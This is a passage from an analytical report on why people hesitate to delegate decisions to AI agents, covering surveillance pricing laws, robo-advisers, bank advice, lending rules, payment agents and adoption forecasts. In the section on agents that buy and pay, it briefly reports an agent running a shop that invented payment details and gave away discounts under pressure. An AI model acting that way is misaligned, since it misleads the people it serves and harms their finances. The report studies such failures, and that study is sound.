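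Buyers most reliably dislike paying more than other customers. *The Impact of Algorithmic Price Discrimination on Consumers’ Perceived Betrayal* cites research in which people found this more unfair than price differences between shops or over time. It also describes regular customers' annoyance at discovering that new ones pay less. People seem to treat the price other customers pay as the normal price, and a personalized price departs from it whether a person or a program sets it.

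All of these are stated preferences, and most come from imagined purchases. They suggest that a shop would gain little goodwill by replacing its algorithm with a human who charged the same range of prices.

### Disputes over personalized prices

Critics use the term "surveillance pricing" for a seller's use of personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. Most of the evidence comes from outsiders who compared prices. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation in which the Target app priced a 55-inch television at $499 or $599 depending on where the shopper was standing. *The Hidden Risks of AI-Driven Pricing* (Watermark Consulting, 2026) describes a test by Consumer Reports and two other groups, in which dozens of people used the grocery service Instacart to buy the same products from the same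 shop at the same time. Prices for a single item differed by as much as 20%.

The Instacart test shows that people paid different prices, but not why. A seller trying out prices on random customers would produce the same pattern without using any personal data. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, writes that people believe grocery stores, ride services and airlines use surveillance pricing widely, but that public evidence is limited. Many of the suspected companies deny using it. The New York City Council relied partly on a whistleblower, who said a ride company's app charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

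Legislators have acted without waiting for better evidence. New York State began with a disclosure law. Since 10 November 2025, companies that use a person's data to set a price have had to print the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to Regulatory Oversight's *New York Begins Enforcing Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act* (2025). The National Retail Federation, a trade group, had sued on free-speech grounds but failed to block the law. Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* adds that a violation can cost up to $1,000 without proof of harm, and that the law exempts insurers and federally regulated financial institutions, among others. In January 2026 the state's attorney general wrote to Instacart questioning whether its disclosures were clear enough.

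Other legislators went straight to bans. By mid-November 2026, New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and the city of Seattle had banned surveillance pricing, and New York's legislature had passed a ban that the governor had not signed. On 12 November the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for its own ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. The ban still allows genuine discounts, such as loyalty programmes and lower prices for students and veterans. Uber was among the companies that argued against it, according to *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026).

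The federal government has been more cautious. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, published a draft policy on personalized prices. The FTC said that it lacks the power to ban them outright but that sellers who conceal them may be breaking the law. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* lists some of the draft's examples of suspect prices. In one, much like the case of the tenant with a job near the house, a ride company charges a user more because her phone shows that she hasn't installed any competitor's app.

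On 28 October the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber, Instacart, Target and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, notes that the inquiry is a study, not a finding that any of them broke the law, and that the companies have 45 days to answer, which gives them until about the middle of December.

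The industry's best argument is that personalized prices help people who can't pay much. The trade group CCIA says that lower-income consumers generally gain the most from them, and that New York's label stigmatizes a useful tool. Personalized prices can help these consumers. Suppose a product costs a shop $4, and one buyer would pay up to $12 for it and another up to $7. With a single price, the shop charges $12 and sells only to the first buyer, because that makes $8 of profit, while charging both buyers $7 would make $6. With personalized prices, it can also sell to the second buyer for $6, and nobody is worse off.

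With a third buyer who would pay up to $7, the best single price is $7, which brings in $9, and all three people buy. Personalized prices would let the shop charge the first buyer as much as $12. So whether buyers gain depends on who they are and what the shop would otherwise have charged, and only the shop has the data to work that out.

### Whether disclosure changes purchases

New York's label shows that a seller used personal data, but not which data or whether the price is higher or lower than other people's. Under the FTC's draft, sellers should also disclose the basis for the personalization and the type of data they used, according to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *How to Test New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Law* suggests adding the range and average of the prices a company has charged over the previous six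 months, which would let a buyer judge whether she was getting a bad price.

Telling shoppers that a price is personalised may do little. *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* reports a laboratory experiment that the OECD ran in Ireland and Chile. Notices on shopping websites had only limited effects on whether participants noticed and understood personalised prices, and the researchers could not confirm a significant effect on purchases. People who say in surveys that personalised pricing should be illegal may not look for a notice about it when they shop.

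Disclosure had a larger effect when people could use the information. In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat (2024) offered to sell participants a $10 Walmart gift card in up to four rounds, with a chance that one round would count for real. The price started at $7, rose by $1 after each purchase, and fell by $1 after each refusal, but Porat did not tell participants this rule.

Suppose a participant values the card at $9. If she buys whenever the price is below that, she pays $7 and then $8, refuses at $9, and pays $8 in the last round, for a total gain of $4. If she refuses twice and then buys at $5 and $6, she gains $7. Some participants did refuse offers they would otherwise have accepted to bring the price down. More did so when Porat told them that their choices could affect later prices.

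Other participants could also stop the algorithm from collecting their data, or delete it afterwards. They tended to do this in rounds when they had bought the card, but not when they had refused it, so the algorithm's data overrepresented their refusals.

The participants were bargaining with the algorithm for a better price, not protesting on moral grounds, and there is no sign that they wanted a human to set the price. There was some evidence that bargaining this way led them to pass up offers worth taking. The tactic would be much harder to use in a real shop, where a buyer doesn't know which of her actions matter and may need the product today.

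### Who can stop a seller from delegating

In the pricing experiment, rival firms punished participants who delegated. A rival saw every price the other firm charged and could often tell that an algorithm was setting them. Under full delegation, participants estimated on average an 81% chance that their opponent had used the algorithm when the opponent had, and a 38% chance when the opponent had not. A shopper, by contrast, usually sees one price once. She can't compare it with her neighbour's, and if it seems high, she can't tell whether an algorithm, a manager or a shortage is responsible.

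Sellers may still hold back because they fear being found out. Spann and colleagues interviewed five pricing executives and received usable answers from 71 pricing managers. They conclude that fear of a customer backlash discourages firms from using algorithms in ways buyers would find unfair. Managers have an obvious reason to give that impression, but such fear makes sense for firms with regular customers and a reputation to lose.

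In the rule for delegating, the backlash is part of the reputational cost $r$. If $q$ is the chance that buyers find out and $L$ is what the seller would then lose,

$$r = qL$$

Suppose personalized prices would earn an online shop an extra $20,000 a month and a scandal would cost it $1 million. If the manager feels no moral discomfort, she uses them as long as she thinks the chance of exposure in any month is below 2%. Whistleblowers, journalists and groups that can send dozens of people to buy the same groceries affect that chance much more than individual shoppers, who have little effect on it.

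A compulsory label raises $q$ to 100%, but it probably also makes $L$ much smaller, because shoppers won't be scandalized by a notice they have scrolled past for months. The shop still loses the business of people who read the label and leave. If that business is worth less than $20,000 a month, the shop prints the label and carries on. The FTC expects some informed buyers to avoid such shops or hide their browsing, but the OECD's experiment gives little reason to think many will. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* argues for going beyond disclosure and limiting how businesses may use personal data.

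A fine of $1,000 per violation is a stronger deterrent, since twenty proven violations a month would cancel the shop's gain. But someone has to prove them, and the evidence is in the seller's own systems. European law has had this problem for years. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Personalised Pricing*, argue that the GDPR already requires companies to disclose the most controversial forms of personalized pricing and obtain consent first, yet they found no sign that companies were doing either. The FTC's orders to the nine companies matter because a regulator can demand records that shoppers never see.

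Even a well-enforced ban would still let AI agents set prices without using personal data. Duane Morris' *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026) distinguishes prices based on a consumer's personal data from those that an algorithm bases on demand, supply or stock, which the disclosure law doesn't cover. The bans are also aimed at the use of personal data, so a shop could obey them and still let an agent change every price each hour, provided that everyone who came in during that hour paid the same.

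## Finance

A person investing her own savings, an adviser investing a client's and a lender judging a loan application can all hand the decision to an AI agent. They differ in who bears the result:

| Decision | Who chooses whether to delegate | Who bears the result |
|---|---|---|
| Investing one's own money | The investor | The investor |
| Investing a client's money | The adviser or her bank | The client |
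| Judging a borrower | The lender | The borrower, and the lender if the loan goes bad |

An investor whose agent loses her savings has mostly harmed herself, so her moral cost $m$ should be close to zero, and any reluctance to delegate should come from doubts about how well the agent invests. The cost could be higher if she cares what her money pays for, such as tobacco or weapons, or negative if she dreads being solely to blame for a loss. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) cites an experiment by Holzmeister and co-authors (2022) in which investors delegated more readily to an algorithm than to a person, and in which trust and the wish to shift blame both played an important role.

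A financial adviser risks her client's money, so she may feel uneasy on the client's behalf and also fear losing the client. A lender's position is most like that of the manager with 300 applications, because borrowers have no say in who or what judges them.

### Funds run by algorithms

The best-known evidence of reluctance among investors predates ChatGPT. *Robo-investment aversion* (Niszczota and Kaszás, 2020) reports five online experiments with 3,828 people. In the first three, participants imagined that either a human manager or a computer algorithm could exclude companies from their pension or mutual fund, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they would permit this. In the first experiment, human managers scored 2.95 and algorithms 2.64, so participants were not keen on either. Warning some participants that the exclusions might reduce their returns made no difference to their ratings.

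Niszczota and Kaszás expected the reluctance to be stronger for morally controversial companies. Three of their experiments compared controversial companies with ordinary ones, and the results conflict:

| Experiment | Measure | Controversial companies | Ordinary companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined fund (1,231 people) | Human's lead over the algorithm in the ratings | 0.51 points | 0.77 points |
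| Paid choice of forecaster (705 people) | Share who chose humans | 52% | 44% |
| Choice after learning that both were about equally accurate (743 people) | Share who chose humans | 57% | 58% |

Only the paid experiment fits the prediction. When Niszczota and Kaszás combined the two experiments in which people chose a forecaster, they found no statistically significant difference between controversial and ordinary companies.

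The last row of the table comes closer to measuring an objection on principle, because participants knew that the humans and the algorithm had performed similarly. Only 57% of them chose the humans, and some of those may still have had practical reasons. The researchers had also told participants that accuracy could vary between industries, and people who chose the humans mentioned industries in their explanations four times as often as people who chose the algorithm. Participants who owned shares or mutual funds showed no clear preference for humans.

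People who say that algorithms should not run funds may themselves own a fund that an algorithm runs. According to figures that Niszczota and Kaszás cite, such funds already made up 35% of the American stock market in 2020.

Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, found no reluctance to use an algorithm when money was involved. They let young adults tie their pay to the results of either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. Participants cared about returns and had no strong preference between the two. After mistakes, they did not lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human manager, which matches the later findings on AI share forecasters. But they were slow to move to the algorithm because they could not tell skill from luck.

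In investing, it is hard to distinguish reluctance to use an algorithm from a lack of evidence that it performs better. Suppose an algorithm beats a human manager by an average of two percentage points a year, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of ten points. After $n$ years, the average gap has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{n}$ points, so an investor would need about 100 years of results before a two-point lead was twice its standard error. An investor who stays with the human manager for a decade may simply not have seen convincing evidence that the algorithm is better.

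### Returns against control

In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) measured how much people care about keeping control when they also care about the outcome. They asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their income through either an algorithm or a human expert. The algorithm and the expert each offered a return of 3% or 21%, and each either left the participant the final say or invested without asking. Participants marked their preference on a seven-point scale.

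The algorithm's offered return explained about 26% of the variation in participants' answers, and the expert's explained 20%. Control explained only 1% to 2%. In a second experiment, 210 people had a real £1 to invest. Returns again mattered most, and control had no significant effect. Neither experiment found a significant overall preference for the human or the algorithm.

In a third experiment, which used a dating service instead of investing, control mattered more than how accurately the service matched people. Participants also slightly preferred the human matchmaker. Schaap and Bosse suggest that people judge a date by more personal and less clearly defined standards than an investment.

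But the sizes of the rewards may explain part of the difference. A return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%, whereas the dating service was either 95% or 75% accurate. On £10,000, an investor who insisted on control could give up £1,800 a year. A real investor is more likely to be choosing between, say, 6% and 7%, and might well give up £100 a year to keep the final say. The experiments show that people will give up control of their money for a large gain, but they don't measure how much people would pay to keep it.

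### Software that invests by default

Lambrecht and his colleagues tested what happens when an algorithm invests unless its owner stops it. In 2022 they gave 742 people in Britain £50 each to invest in a ten-week experimental market, and later paid 100 of them the value of their portfolios. One group invested unaided. Another received weekly advice from a robo-adviser, a program that works out a portfolio to suit a person's attitude to risk. For a third group, the program invested the money itself, and participants could override it.

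Roughly 80% of those invited signed up in every group, so offering the robo-adviser neither attracted people nor put them off. By the tenth week, 39% of the unaided investors held all their money in a cash-like asset that lost 10% of its value every week, compared with 25% of those who received advice and 0.4% of those whose program invested by default. The researchers estimate that the default was worth almost £7.50 more per person than investing unaided, as measured by the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed sum that an investor would value as much as her risky portfolio.

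The 0.4% partly reflects the design. An investor who did nothing was in the market if the program invested for her, but started in cash if it didn't. Being in the market could also mean having very little money in it, because the program kept 93% of the most cautious investors' money in the cash-like asset during the later weeks.

Anyone who objected to a machine investing their money could override it. In the default group, about a third of the people who visited the platform did so to change the program's plan, while the rest mostly checked their portfolios or confirmed the program's choice. Much of the apparent reluctance to delegate investments may be reluctance to do anything about them, and a default can turn that inaction into delegation without changing anyone's opinion of algorithms.

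### AI advice and AI traders

Chatbots spread faster than robo-advisers, which people adopted slowly. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that around half of adults in the United States and Britain say they use language models for financial guidance. This may be more than the share who consult a human adviser.

Other surveys give lower figures. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey of Americans who had looked for financial guidance in the previous year. Of these, 18% had used AI tools, 32% had consulted a professional and 73% had searched the internet. They had the most confidence in professionals and much less in AI. Much of the gap between 18% and a half is probably due to wording, since a question about "advice or information" also counts people who asked a chatbot what a bond is.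 Neither figure measures delegation, because the people who asked still made the decisions.

AI financial advice is fairly good. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans to write questions about saving and investing, gave the questions to the language model GPT-5.2, and simulated a lifetime of following its answers. Most people would have moved closer to what economists recommend, with bigger savings buffers and more diversified share funds. But the model also advised sharp cuts in spending after a job loss, even when the simulated person had enough savings to avoid them.

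It also recommended fewer shares to women than to men. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third remained when the researchers attached "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to identical questions. A woman who knew this would have both a practical and a moral reason to distrust the advice, since she would be getting a worse answer because of her sex if the larger amount was right for her.

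Kapadia and colleagues tested whether people react to the source of AI advice or to how it reads. They showed 285 American adults advice on financial decisions in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. Some participants saw the correct source label, some a wrong one and some none. The style of the advice had broader effects than the label, although an expert label did make the source seem more knowledgeable. In a separate ranking, people preferred the planner's style even without labels.

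So people prefer human advisers partly because they like the way advisers write, and a language model can imitate that style. But the participants were unusually familiar with AI. Two-thirds had already used it for their own finances, and people who avoid it might have paid more attention to the label.

Letting an AI trade is riskier than asking it for advice. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports simulations in which AI agents formed biased expectations about prices, much as human investors do, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Human investors often fail to act on their expectations because they have to log in and place an order, but the AI agents traded on theirs. A person who wrongly expects a boom may lose little because she never gets round to buying, while an agent with the same expectation would buy at once. Giving such an agent only a small budget is a sensible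 response to this risk and needn't reflect a moral objection.

### Advice with a banker behind it

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bank that uses AI to advise clients should keep a human adviser involved. They ran the test with one of Germany's largest savings banks in the autumn of 2021. Clients decided whether to invest in personal loans to strangers through an online lending platform.

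In one study, researchers trained an AI model on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right 73% of the time. Twenty-seven bankers then assessed ten loans each, saw the AI's risk rating, and made a final recommendation. Their recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases and were about as accurate as the AI's.

The researchers then approached customers in two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. Each customer had €100 to invest in each of ten loans and decided twice, once before and once after receiving advice. One group received advice from the AI alone, a second from a banker who had worked with the AI, and a third received the banker's advice without learning that AI was involved. At least one in ten customers received the real proceeds of one of their decisions.

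On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% of the time when the AI advised alone. Across all ten loans, with statistical controls, a banker's involvement raised the rate by 15.5 percentage points. Because the advice was mostly good, customers with a banker also earned about 45% more, by the researchers' estimate.

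Two results count against the explanation that customers followed the advice more because they thought a banker improved it. Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it about as often as those who knew that an AI had helped, so customers did not seem to be responding to a combination of skills. The effect was also concentrated in the riskier loans, where reassurance would matter most.

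In 2024 the researchers repeated the test online with identical advice for everyone, and told participants that the advice was right about 70% of the time, whoever gave it. The 87 participants in the analysis still followed the advice about seven percentage points more often when a banker was involved. They had guessed beforehand that a banker working alone would be right less than 70% of the time.

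So clients followed the advice largely because a banker was involved, but it is less clear why this mattered to them. Yang and colleagues emphasise emotional trust, which rose with a banker's involvement among participants who felt unsure of their own decisions. But adding emotional trust to the analysis reduced the banker's effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so most of the effect remains unexplained. Participants were not significantly more likely to feel that they shared responsibility with the banker than with the AI, although a sample of 87 could easily miss a modest difference.

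Few of these customers can have thought it *wrong* for an AI to advise them. Their preference for a banker looks like an objection on principle by the definitions used so far, because it persists when the AI is equally accurate, but they seem to have wanted reassurance. A bank can provide that with a few minutes of a banker's time, though it would also have made these customers more likely to follow bad advice.

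The adviser has little to gain from hiding her use of AI. Customers who knew the banker had used AI followed the advice about five percentage points less often than those who did not know, but the difference was not statistically significant. An adviser who fears for her reputation may be overestimating $r$, at least while she still signs the advice herself.

### Lending

The AI in the savings-bank experiment recommended lending if it expected this to pay more than not lending. In the simplest case, a default loses the whole loan. If $p$ is the chance of default and $i$ the interest rate, the lender should then lend when

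$$(1-p)(1+i) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{i}{1+i}$$

At an interest rate of 25%, a lender breaks even when the chance of default is 20%, assuming that defaulters repay nothing. It therefore refuses an applicant with a 25% chance of default, although three out of four people like her would have repaid. Refusing her does not reduce the lender's expected profit. She can complain that the lender treated her as a member of a group, and a more accurate model would resolve this complaint only if it could distinguish the people in the group who would repay from those who would not.

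A human loan officer may use the same limit but can ask about things the model leaves out. The model in the experiment used only seven facts about each loan, including the borrower's income, her occupation and the purpose of the loan. An applicant who starts a better-paid job next month has a practical reason to want a person to look at her case.

The 27 bankers offer some evidence of how loan officers respond to an AI's judgement. They moved towards its ratings after seeing them, but their final recommendations still differed from the AI's in three cases out of ten. Their changes did not improve accuracy, whereas those in the loan study that Irlenbusch cites did.

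However, the bankers were judging old loans, so no borrower was waiting for an answer. A loan officer who has to turn down a family might be relieved to let an agent do it, as some participants in the donation experiments were. If so, no one at the lender will argue for a human decision.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it entitle a refused credit applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just tell her that her score was too low, whether a person or a program calculated it. She can use a reason such as "too short a time in your current job" to correct an error or to apply again later. But the Act gives her no general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

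Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions in credit as well as hiring. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A refusal signed by a loan officer can therefore still fall under Article 22. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit goes further. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower, the borrower can ask for a human to intervene, explain the assessment and review the decision. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

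An explanation mostly addresses doubts about performance, because it lets the borrower find mistakes. Human review can also reveal mistakes, and it answers the objection that no person considered her case. But a reviewer who sees the same seven facts and applies the same 20% limit will refuse her again. The review helps her only if the reviewer is willing to consider new information and has the authority to act on it.

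### Agents that buy and pay

People give up more control to an agent that makes payments than to a robo-adviser with an override, because a payment can be hard to recover. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study in which 248 people used a language-model agent for everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying online. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected both trust and results.

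They also cite less encouraging tests. An agent that ran a small shop for a month invented payment details, priced goods below cost and gave discounts to customers who pressed for them. In experiments where agents negotiated with each other, consumers who used weaker models got systematically worse deals. Better models should reduce such errors, but a buyer whose agent is weaker than the seller's will still be at a disadvantage.

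In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people wanted more automation when they trusted the agent more and expected it to save them money. Privacy concerns made no difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. People were most willing to delegate communication and travel, and least willing to delegate health and professional matters. Personal finance was in neither group.

Respondents who were open to some AI help also described the help they wanted. Across all the survey's scenarios, they asked the agent to carry out the task itself in 48% of answers, but explicitly reserved the right to approve, choose or override in only 9%. Many who didn't mention this right may have taken it for granted, since nobody asked them about it directly.

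Fear of loss can stop a person from delegating payments even when she has no moral objection. Suppose an agent that does her shopping saves her time worth $100 a month, and she thinks there is a 2% chance each month that a fraudster will trick it into emptying whatever account it can reach. If it can reach $8,000, her expected loss is $160 a month, so she refuses. Giving it a card with a $500 limit reduces her expected loss to $10, and she accepts without having changed her opinion of AI.

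Unclear liability makes the fear worse. American rules on electronic transfers limit a customer's loss to $50 if a thief uses her card and she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it. This limit does not apply if she gave the card to the person who made the payment, unless she had told the bank that this person could no longer use it. Legislators had people such as relatives and employees in mind. A customer who gives her card details to an agent that then pays a fraudster could be treated like someone who lent her card to a relative, and lose the protection. The bank, the shop and the agent's developer could each argue that someone else should pay.

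Offering a spending limit and refunds for the agent's mistakes would help test whether people refuse to delegate purchases because they fear losing money. Those who start using the agent after such an offer were worried about money. Those who still refuse have some other objection, though not necessarily a moral one. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people wanted less automation when they feared that it would make their lives less fulfilling. Someone who enjoys choosing her mother's birthday present, for example, may not want to delegate it even if any mistake would be refunded.

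I expect few refusals to remain for routine purchases, because the person who delegates them nearly always pays for a mistake. More would remain if the agent spent an elderly parent's money, since the parent would bear the loss and the child would have to explain it.

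## What moral reluctance does to forecasts of agent adoption

Most forecasts of how widely firms will use AI agents combine three estimates: which tasks the technology could do, where it would cost less than a person, and how quickly firms usually adopt something new. None of these estimates accounts for a manager who turns down a cheaper agent because delegating feels wrong to her. Forecasters will tend to count her as a late adopter, whether she changes her mind next year or never does.

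### From capability to use

*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy McKinsey's research arm, starts by comparing what existing machines can do with the skill that each kind of work requires. It includes some machines that had only worked in a laboratory. It estimates that these machines could in theory take over 57% of American working hours, with agents doing 44% and robots 13%. Its "agents" include any software that automates nonphysical work, so the category is much broader than AI agents that make decisions.

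The McKinsey Global Institute report "Agents, Robots, and Us" estimates that current technology could in theory automate activities that take up about 57% of US work hours, but it doesn't present this figure as a forecast of use. According to the report, adoption may take decades because it also depends on factors such as policy, wages, the cost of installing the technology and the time needed to develop it. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread. In 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its software in the cloud, although the technology had been widely available since the mid-2000s.

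Moral reluctance is not on Yee and colleagues' list, but their estimate indirectly reflects a preference for people. They treat work that draws on social and emotional skills, about a third of all nonphysical hours, as mostly beyond AI's reach, and mention only in passing that customers, students and patients often prefer a person to be there. They therefore leave a psychologist's hours out of the total on the grounds that machines can't do the job, and forecasters will add those hours as machines improve.

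AI may soon be able to do much of a therapist's work. *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr, cites a University of Geneva study in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence and people averaged 56%. But Friis and Riley found that support for automating therapists' work did not rise when people imagined a better and cheaper AI. A forecaster who counts therapists' hours as automatable will include work that most people still want a person to do.

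The research firm Gartner (2026) expects at least 80% of governments to deploy agents for routine decisions by 2028. It also expects 70% of government agencies to require, by 2029, an explanation and a human in the loop for every automated decision that affects services to citizens. Both forecasts could come true, because a town whose agent prepares parking permits for a clerk to approve would count towards each. The 80% figure therefore indicates how many governments may use an agent for something, but very little about how many decisions they will fully delegate.

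Gartner used a better unit, the share of decisions, in a June 2025 forecast. It predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own by 2028, up from 0% in 2024, according to Allwork.Space's *40% Of Agentic AI Projects Will Fail By 2027* (2025). The project failures predicted in the headline come from hype outpacing financial returns.

Gartner (2026) expects more than half of enterprises to stop paying for AI assistants by 2028 and to prefer systems that commit to completing the work. It predicts that disruption will come first in work that needs many approvals, where waiting for a person causes delay. Some of those approvals remain only because nobody has removed them, but others exist because somebody wanted a person to be accountable for the decision, and saving time won't change that.

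### How an earlier forecast turned out

In 2017 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the likelihood that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations, and classified 47% of jobs as high risk. They identified three obstacles to automation: handling objects in messy surroundings, creativity, and social intelligence. These are all limits on what machines can do and don't take into account what people want.

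Broady and colleagues compared these estimates with what happened to employment and wages between 2019 and 2024. They could match 70 occupations:

| Estimated risk of automation | Occupations | Occupations that lost jobs | Average change in employment | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | 21 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (30% to 70%) | 18 | 11 | −6% | +21% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | 8 | +8% | +22% |

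Low-risk occupations grew while the others shrank, so the estimates had some predictive value. But the high-risk group included both the largest decline, telemarketers (−51%), and the largest gain, models (+131%). Without models, the high-risk average falls to about −6%, the same as for the moderate group. Broady and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not treat such scores as forecasts of job loss.

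This is a weak test, especially of moral reluctance. The averages give tiny occupations the same weight as huge ones. The 70 occupations come from lists of the jobs most and least suited to Microsoft's AI assistant, so they don't represent the whole economy. The period also includes the pandemic and ends before firms used agents much.

Employment is also a poor measure of adoption. Yee and colleagues point out that the number of American radiologists grew by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024 while AI advanced rapidly in their field. A preference for human contact did not obviously protect massage therapists, whose numbers fell by 10%, though the pandemic is a likely reason for the decline.

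### Why early figures can't settle the question

Forecasters commonly draw the spread of a technology as an S-shaped curve:

$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $A(t)$ is the share of decisions that agents make in year $t$, $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the speed of adoption, and $t_0$ is the year in which adoption reaches half of the ceiling. Temporary reluctance delays $t_0$, while lasting reluctance lowers $K$.

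While adoption is still low, the formula is close to $Ke^{r(t - t_0)}$. Halving the ceiling then has the same effect as making $t_0$ later by $\ln 2 / r$ years, which is about ten months if $r$ is 0.8. Suppose that one industry will never delegate more than half of its decisions, and that another will delegate all of them but is ten months behind:

| Years since the start | Ceiling of 50%, halfway there after 5 years | Ceiling of 100%, halfway there after 5.9 years |
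|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 34.5% | 52.7% |
| 10 | 49.1% | 96.5% |

Two years of data could fit either a curve in which reluctant people eventually delegate or one in which they never do, and by the tenth year the wrong curve would be off by almost half of all decisions. Gartner's 15% forecast for 2028 falls in the part of the curve where the industries still look much alike, so even if it proves right, it won't show whether the people who refused will eventually delegate. Forecasters have to learn that from people's reasons for refusing and from who has the power to refuse.

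### A worked example

Suppose that a decision costs $5 when a person makes it, and that an agent would decide equally well. The decision-maker's moral cost is $0 for 40% of decisions, $3 for 30%, and $4.80 for 18%. For the last 12%, it is beyond any price. All of these numbers are invented. She delegates a decision when the saving is larger than her moral cost:

| Cost of the agent | Saving per decision | Forecast from cost alone | Adoption | Adoption after a compulsory trial |
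|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $2.00 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| $1.00 | $4.00 | 100% | 70% | 88% |
| $0.10 | $4.90 | 100% | 88% | 88% |

A forecaster who considers only cost predicts that agents will make every decision once they cost less than $5. This forecast overestimates adoption by 60 percentage points when an agent costs $3 and by 12 points when it costs ten cents. Cutting the price from $3 to ten cents raises adoption from 40% to 88%, even though people's moral views stay the same.

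However, cheaper agents can't raise adoption above 88%, because even a free agent saves only $5 per decision, which is less than the moral cost of delegating the last 12%. A moral cost of $6 has the same effect here as an infinite one, but the benefit of a better agent could outweigh it. If each of the agent's decisions were worth $2 more than a person's, a free agent would gain the decision-maker $7, and she would accept it despite the $6 moral cost.

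The last column shows adoption if a firm makes its managers use the agent for a few months and habit then reduces each moral cost by a fifth. The $3 cost becomes $2.40 and the $4.80 cost becomes $3.84. At a price of $1, the agent saves $4, which is now enough for the 18% of managers whose moral cost fell to $3.84, so adoption rises from 70% to 88%. At a price of $3, it saves $2, which is still too little to persuade anyone new. The trial changes adoption only if the agent's price is between $0.20 and $1.16 or between $2 and $2.60, and it never changes the decision of managers whose moral cost is unlimited.

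Firms already know what a decision costs them when a person makes it and when an agent does, but researchers would need to measure the moral costs. Friis and Riley's figure for off-limits occupations is also 12%, but it is a share of occupations, not of decisions. Researchers would have to offer managers real savings of different sizes for delegating real decisions and find the smallest saving they would accept. They would also need to measure the effect of a trial period. Cao and colleagues measured how much more their sales workers used an algorithm after three compulsory weeks, but not what the workers would have paid to avoid using it.

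The example also leaves out people who find delegating a relief. Someone with a moral cost of −$2 would pay up to $7 for an agent, more than it costs to decide in person, so real adoption could start earlier than the table suggests.

A forecaster also has to choose whether to count decisions or dollars. Suppose nobody will delegate the most difficult 12% of decisions, which cost $50 each when a person makes them, while the rest cost $5. Agents would make 88% of decisions, but the other 12% would account for 58% of what firms used to spend on deciding, so forecast adoption would be much lower in dollars than in decisions.

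### Firms that mind least

The example has one decision-maker, but many firms choose separately, and the least reluctant will delegate first. Suppose that a recruitment agency charges $20 per application and makes $2 of profit after paying $5 for a person's decision. Its rivals switch to an agent that costs $1 and cut their price to $17. They now make $3 per application, while the agency would lose $1 if it matched their price. Refusing to delegate could put the agency out of business, so it could lose more than the savings it gave up. Competition can therefore push adoption past a ceiling based on each firm's own savings.

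Markets may also weaken the moral concern itself. In a 2013 experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money to let a healthy laboratory mouse be killed. Of those who decided alone, 46% took €10, while 72% to 76% of sellers in a market were willing to accept €10 or less. But the market lasted several rounds, and the people who decided alone did so only once. Björn Bartling and two other economists later concluded that repetition, not the market, had eroded people's morals. If they are right, a firm that makes thousands of similar decisions a week could lose its scruples even without competitors.

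Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, studied a different effect, which is that people who don't mind a job end up doing it. In their model, worker $i$ accepts a job if

$$w - c - \theta_i s \geq u$$

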